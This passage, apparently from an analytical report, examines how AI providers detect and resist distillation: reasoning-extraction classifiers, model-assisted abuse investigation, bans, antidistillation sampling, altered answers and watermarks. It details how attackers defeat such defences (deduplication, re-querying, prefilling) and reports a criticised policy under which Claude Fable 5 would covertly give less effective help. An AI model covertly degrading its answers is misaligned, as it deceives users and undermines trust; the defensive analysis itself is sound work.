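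GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this with the help of targeted training and two classifiers. OpenAI used attacks that had succeeded in the past to train the model to refuse extraction attempts while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks inputs for extraction attempts, and the other checks outputs for leaked reasoning. The output classifier also checks text the model sends to outside tools, which O'Shei describes as a way for reasoning to escape without appearing in the answer.

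OpenAI also changed the API so that the model's reasoning stays tied to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can also no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. Enforcing these rules doesn't require judging anyone's intentions. The rules may explain why attacks on earlier requests went from being the more successful kind to the less successful, but OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the results don't separate their effects. Anthropic has taken a similar approach. According to 许, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history for its newest models.

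Resisting extraction is easier than detecting distillation because the provider knows exactly what it is protecting. It has the original reasoning and can compare it with the response to see whether anything leaked. It can also refuse to reveal that reasoning to anyone. Distillation has no equivalent test, because the provider wants customers to have the answer.

The 0.2% figure covers only extraction attempts, so it doesn't measure the share of distillers that GPT-6.2 Astra misses. A distiller who collected a million ordinary answers would have made no extraction attempts and would not appear in the test. OpenAI also did not publish how often the safeguards block legitimate requests, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI treats coordinated campaigns as a separate problem and looks for them by comparing requests and account details across many users.

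### The model as an analyst

We can make the best case for premise 4 by giving the model in the thought experiment the information it lacked. With access to logs, account records and the results of statistical tests, a copy of the model could compare thousands of exchanges and check whether the accounts behind them had anything else in common. The same model's capability would now be useful because the task is to make sense of a large amount of evidence.

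Anthropic built an early system of this kind, called Clio, and described it in December 2024. Clio used Claude to summarise conversations, grouped similar summaries, and then had Claude describe each group. Anthropic designed it to study how people used Claude without having staff read individual conversations, but it also proved good at finding abuse. In one case, it revealed a network of automated accounts producing text to manipulate search engines, a pattern that broke the rules even though no single conversation did. Anthropic also used Clio to find people reselling access to Claude, and many distillers now get access through such resellers.

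In 2025, Anthropic described a related method in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that reviewers can find harm that only shows up across many interactions. That April, it said its investigators had used both methods to look for misuse. The cases in that report included an operation that ran more than 100 fake political accounts on social media. A distillation campaign presents a similar problem because it spreads harmless-looking requests over many accounts.

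An analyst could also find out why a group of accounts looks unusual, which statistical detectors can't do. Khilar's detectors flagged honest teams running a mathematics test, and would also have trouble with students doing the same homework. A model that read a few dozen of the students' requests could notice that they all came from one worksheet and contained the usual mistakes. In the earlier illustration, the statistical test raised 267 alarms a day, of which 200 were false. If the model correctly dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the genuine ones, about 64 of the remaining 84 would be genuine, and precision would rise from 25% to 76%. Nobody has published those two rates for a real service, so the figures only illustrate how much such an analyst might help.

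A model would also be better than simple matching at linking accounts. A distiller who has reworded one prompt thousands of times leaves no shared template, but a model can recognise that the versions ask for the same thing. It could then check whether the accounts also share payment details or timing, and look for an innocent explanation, such as that they all use the same popular open-source agent.

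The cost would be modest if cheaper tests had already narrowed the search, for example to the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February case. At 3,000 tokens per exchange and $5 per million tokens, reading all 16 million exchanges would cost $240,000. Reading 20 from each account would cost $7,200 and should usually be enough to tell what the account is used for. The saving disappears if the model has to find those accounts itself among millions of others.

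It is unclear how well this works on distillation. In February, Anthropic said it relied on classifiers, behavioural fingerprinting and tools that detect coordinated accounts, and did not mention using Claude to investigate. Distillation is also harder to confirm than spam networks or fake political accounts, which leave public traces that investigators can check, such as social media posts. A distiller's training data stays private, so an analyst may never learn whether its conclusion was right.

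Using the model as an analyst keeps some weaknesses of the other arrangements. The analyst still reads text that the suspects wrote. If it forms a theory early in a long investigation, it may come to rate that theory too favourably, for the same reason that models overrate their own code. A fresh copy could review the evidence but would share some of the first copy's blind spots, so a human should probably check the payment records and other facts that don't depend on a model's interpretation.

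Timing is a bigger problem, because an analyst can only examine exchanges that have already happened. It might stop a campaign that runs for weeks, but not one that needs only a few hundred examples. It also can't read requests that a cloud company withholds or that the provider has deleted. If a distiller buys conversations from a reseller, the analyst could examine every one and correctly conclude that ordinary customers wrote them.

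## Acting on a suspicion

Premise 5 is that a provider can act on a detector's flags without harming honest users. In the earlier illustration, only a quarter of the flagged traffic windows came from the distiller. Review by a capable model raised that share to about three-quarters. Whether this is accurate enough depends on what the provider does to the accounts it suspects.

Suppose that acting against a distiller is worth $B$ to the provider, and that acting against an honest customer by mistake costs $C$. If a suspect is distilling with probability $p$, acting pays on average when $pB > (1-p)C$, or

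$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

An extra check that barely inconveniences an honest customer, say $C = 0.01B$, is worth making when the probability of distillation is about 1%. If a wrong ban does twenty times as much harm as a correct one does good, banning requires a probability of 95%. At a precision of 25%, the provider should use only responses for which $C$ is less than a third of $B$.

This rule leaves out what the distiller learns. A response that reveals how the provider detects distillers makes the next campaign harder to find, so the real benefit of responding is smaller than $B$.

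### From extra checks to refusal

| Response | Cost to an honest customer | What a distiller learns |
|---|---|---|
| More checks | Some privacy, and possibly a delay | Usually nothing |
| Rate limit | Large jobs stall | How much traffic the provider tolerates |
| Identity verification | Time and personal documents, which some customers lack | That the account is under suspicion |
| Refusal, or an answer from a weaker model | One good answer | Which wording to avoid |
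| Altered answers | A worse answer, possibly without knowing it | Nothing, until it tests the answers |
| Ban | The service, and anything built on it | Which accounts the provider has linked |

Rate limits slow down a distiller that has few accounts. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, its 3,500 accounts averaged about 860 exchanges a day each. A limit of 100 a day per account would have cut the daily total from 3 million to 350,000, and Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to get back to 3 million. One proxy network was already running about 20,000. The same limit would stop an honest programmer's coding agent after a few jobs, since one job can take dozens of exchanges. A provider could exempt customers with a long payment history, but distillers can buy old accounts.

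Identity verification makes new accounts harder to open, because a convincing identity is harder to obtain than an email address. Anthropic has tightened it for the education, security research and start-up accounts that resellers abuse, according to SecurityBrief UK. Honest applicants in these groups, such as independent researchers and founders of new companies, may also struggle to prove who they are. Verification doesn't stop a company that signs up under its own name, or a reseller that passes the check and later sells its customers' logs.

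A mistaken refusal does little harm if the customer can see it, because they can reword the request, complain or go to a competitor. But a distiller also learns from a visible refusal that a particular wording failed. The lab that sent Anthropic over 12,000 test requests needed this information to find the techniques that worked. A provider can make refusals less informative by giving no reason, but this also makes them more frustrating for honest customers.

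### Bans and spare accounts

webindia123 reports that OpenAI detected several distillation campaigns in 2026 and acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with the pace rising significantly over the summer. OpenAI bans whole networks of accounts at once, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. OpenAI's fairly modest stated aim is for distillers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost.

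The number of bans is a poor measure of success. It rises when OpenAI gets better at detection, but also when more companies distil its models or the same distillers keep opening new accounts. It also includes any customers OpenAI banned by mistake. If 1% of 20,000 weekly bans were wrong, 200 customers would lose access every week.

A ban costs a distiller only the price of a replacement account. Suppose a replacement costs $20 and collects 500 exchanges a day. If the account lasts four days, it collects 2,000 exchanges and adds one cent to the cost of each. That is a small increase, since a response of 5,000 tokens at $15 per million already costs 7.5 cents. If the provider bans the account after two hours, the distiller gets only about 42 exchanges, and the added cost is 48 cents each. Bans therefore need to be fast to make distillation much more expensive.

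A campaign with enough spare accounts can continue while the provider bans the old ones. Alibaba's second pool of accounts served this purpose. Banning a whole network is more effective because it can remove the spares too. But an account that has never sent a request has no prompts or timing to link it to the others, so the provider has to rely on payment and sign-up details.

Banning whole networks also multiplies mistakes, because the signals that link a distiller's accounts to each other can link unrelated customers to them too. If 5% of the accounts in a network of 10,000 belong to unrelated customers, one ban wrongly cuts off 500 accounts. Distillers can learn how they were detected by checking which accounts survived a ban. If all the accounts on one payment card disappear and the rest keep working, the provider probably used the card to link them. The provider can hide this by waiting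 and banning all the accounts together, but the distiller keeps collecting data in the meantime.

### How antidistillation sampling works

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to "subtly alter" responses to suspected distillers so that the data is worth less. A distiller that doesn't notice the change would have no reason to switch to a spare account.

A provider that suspects distillation can use antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. This method shifts the probabilities towards tokens that would make a student, a model trained on the output, perform worse. The provider doesn't have the distiller's student, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, instead.

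1. The provider measures the proxy's loss $\ell$ on a skill it wants to protect, such as mathematics. It computes the gradient $\nabla\ell$, the direction in which a change to the proxy's parameters $\theta$ raises the loss fastest.
2. It makes two copies of the proxy, one moved a small distance $\varepsilon$ along the gradient and the other moved the same distance the opposite way. The first copy is slightly worse at mathematics and the second slightly better.
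3. For each token $v$ that the teacher could produce next, it compares the probabilities that the two copies assign:

$$\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p(v;\,\theta+\varepsilon\nabla\ell) - \log p(v;\,\theta-\varepsilon\nabla\ell)}{2\varepsilon}$$

4. The teacher, whose own probability for the token is $p_T(v)$, picks the token from the adjusted distribution

$$q(v) \propto p_T(v)\, e^{\lambda\Delta(v)}$$

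If the worse copy favours a token, $\Delta$ is positive, and a student that trains on that token should move towards the worse copy. The score is calculated for each token and approximates, with the sign reversed, the value of a training example in Allouah and colleagues' work. The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength, and 0 gives ordinary sampling.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the probabilities become 44%, 36% and 20%. The first token is still the most likely, but over hundreds of tokens the teacher picks many more unlikely tokens, and some of them lead to wrong answers.

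Libon and colleagues report that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the method lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20% while the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. Few providers could impose that drop on all their customers. If they apply the method only to suspects, the harm to honest users again depends on how often the detector wrongly flags them.

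### What happened when researchers tested altered answers

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine simpler ways to alter answers. A 14-billion-parameter teacher answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, coding and general instructions. Jiang altered the answers in each of the nine ways, trained a 7-billion-parameter student on each version, and compared each student with one trained on the original answers.

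| Defence | Settings | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Have another model paraphrase the answer | Three strengths | Within 3% of the undefended student on every test |
| Replace some answers with plausible wrong ones | 5%, 15% or 30% of answers | Conversation score fell as the share rose, from 8.20 out of 10 with no defence to 7.63 at 30%; mathematics and coding hardly changed |
| Cut off long answers | 512 or 1,024 tokens | No score fell by more than 7% |
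| Remove the reasoning and keep the answer | One setting | Mathematics fell from 67.8% to 31.4%; coding did not suffer |

With the strongest paraphrasing, the student scored 69.4% in mathematics, slightly more than with no defence. When 30% of the answers were wrong, an honest customer would have found the service almost unusable, but the student scored 93.9% in coding, compared with 91.5% without the defence.

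These results probably understate what altered answers can do. Teacher and student came from the same Qwen family, and the student was already good at mathematics. Alibaba had reported 75.5% for it on a larger version of the same test, so it may have had little left to learn from the teacher, and a defence can't remove ability the student already has. On the other hand, Jiang's distiller was naive. It sent each prompt once and trained on the answers without checking them.

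Removing the reasoning worked because the student model learned to give answers without working them out. But Jiang's teacher model wrote its reasoning in the visible answer, so this defence also removes the worked solution that a mathematics tutor is paying for. Customers lose more this way than when a provider hides a separate reasoning trace.

Libon and colleagues argue that calling such a defence effective makes no sense without specifying the attacker. They describe an attacker by its query budget of $Q$ calls, its data budget of $D$ distinct prompts, and an interface profile $P$, which covers what the API lets a customer send, how the provider processes the response, and what the customer gets back. Earlier tests assumed that $Q = D$ and that the distiller did not clean the data.

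A repeat test of antidistillation sampling used 5,231 school mathematics problems, a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion. The teacher's accuracy stayed at or above 70% at all five strengths of the sampling tested.

| What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|
| Trained on the raw answers, one per problem | At higher strengths, the student did worse than with no distillation |
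| Deleted repeated passages first | The student did better than with no distillation at all five strengths |
| Also made at least $2D$ calls, asking again when an answer was wrong | Almost full recovery at the three lowest strengths |
| Also made the teacher begin each answer with the word "First", and used larger query budgets | Almost full recovery at all five strengths |

Deleting repeated passages requires no extra calls and no knowledge of the defence. Asking again costs money, but honest customers also have to ask again when the provider degrades its answers. If each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, a customer needs $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$ attempts on average, or more if some problems are much harder than others. Libon and colleagues therefore also gave the attacker as many calls per problem as an honest customer would need. At the higher strengths, that was enough for almost full recovery.

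Setting the first word of a response, known as prefilling, added about 5 percentage points to the student's accuracy. One ordinary word seems to steer the teacher back to a sensible answer. DeepSeek's API allows prefilling. Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so that part of the attack would fail against newer Claude models, but sending more queries would still work.

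The experiment tested one defence on small models and easy mathematics. The attacker also knew the right answers, so it could recognise wrong ones. A distiller collecting essays or legal arguments has no answer key, and altered responses might do more damage there. Still, the companies accused in 2026 could make millions of exchanges, so a defence that fails when the attacker doubles its calls offers little protection against them.

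Altering answers is an even weaker defence when the student is trained further after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that looked effective immediately after distillation failed after the student went through reinforcement learning. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if the distiller can still roughly reconstruct the reasoning from the model's output, and suggest that defences which consider many requests together might do better.

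The alterations are also hard to keep secret. Suppose a teacher normally solves 90% of a set of problems and the altered version solves 70%. A distiller can include fifty problems with known answers and suspect tampering if the teacher solves 40 or fewer. This test catches the altered version about 96% of the time and gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. It could miss a 5% rate of wrong answers, but in Jiang's experiment, even a 30% rate did little harm to the student's mathematics and coding.

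### The honesty objection

Secretly altering an honest customer's answers may harm them more than banning them. A banned customer can use another company's model, but one who receives a subtly wrong calculation may put it in a report, and can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Secretly altering answers also affects customers the provider never suspects, because they can't be sure that a bad answer is an ordinary mistake.

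Anthropic faced this objection when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the model's system card, the document that describes its safeguards. Fable would covertly give less effective help with building frontier language models, through methods such as modifying the prompt or steering the model's activations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 30,000 requests a day on a service that handles 100 million. The policy did not cover distillation, and the system card described the safeguards against distillation as visible.

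Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user it won't, Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert called the loss of access "appalling", and Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the policy "secret sabotage". The day after the release, Anthropic promised to make the safeguards visible. It would send flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notify the user, and it would give API customers a reason for any refusal, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

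Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces in a second post, is the closest thing to a provider's defence of secrecy. Anthropic said that attackers can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust enough takes time, while invisible ones can be targeted more narrowly and produce few false positives. It still called its decision "the wrong tradeoff", and told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

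The argument about probing also applies to distillation, because distillers learn from refusals. Even if a provider owes no good answers to someone who has broken its terms, that justifies deceiving only actual distillers, and the provider often can't tell them from honest customers. If the provider warned all customers that it may alter answers, the policy would be more honest, but customers still wouldn't know which answers to distrust.

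Some alterations are already in use. Libon and colleagues cite leaked Claude Code source code showing that the API silently added invented tools to the instructions in some sessions. Invented tools are less objectionable than wrong answers because they could contaminate a distiller's training data while leaving the visible answer correct. Summarising reasoning is also easier to defend, because the provider can do it openly and for everyone.

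### Watermarks and fingerprints

A provider can also mark its outputs and look for the mark in rival models later. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list at every step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count them. If half of all tokens in unmarked text are green, a text of $T$ tokens with $G$ green ones gets the score

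$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

The score measures how far the count is from chance, in standard deviations. A thousand tokens with 600 green ones score 6.3.

A student trained to predict marked text may pick up a weaker preference for the same tokens. If 51% of its tokens are green, the provider needs about 62,500 tokens to reach a score of 5. A score that high would occur by chance about three times in ten million. Once the student is public, the provider could generate that much text for less than a dollar at $15 per million tokens.

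A fingerprint can also be a distinctive behaviour that the student model is unlikely to develop on its own. Claude Code's invented tools might serve as one. If a rival's model tries to call a tool that exists only in those hidden instructions, its developer probably trained it on Claude Code sessions.

Such a mark is evidence that the teacher's output was in the student's training data, but not of how it got there. The developer might have bought the text from a reseller or collected it from public websites, where people often post AI-generated text. A provider could narrow down the source by using a different key for each group of accounts. If the student uses tokens from one group's green list unusually often, the data probably came from that group.

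Distillers can weaken a watermark by having another model paraphrase the answers before training. In Jiang's experiment, paraphrasing hardly affected what the student learned, so a distiller would lose little by doing it. Watermarks also help little when the distiller collects grades, because a single number has almost no room for a pattern.

Even a perfect mark can't prevent copying, because the provider can look for it only once it has access to the student, usually after release. By then the distiller has collected the data and finished training, and if it has published the weights, nobody can recall them. The evidence could still support a lawsuit, or the legislation and tighter export controls that, according to 新智元, OpenAI wants from Congress. With separate keys, the mark could also show which past accounts supplied the training data. Providers lack reliable examples of such accounts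 for training and testing their detectors.
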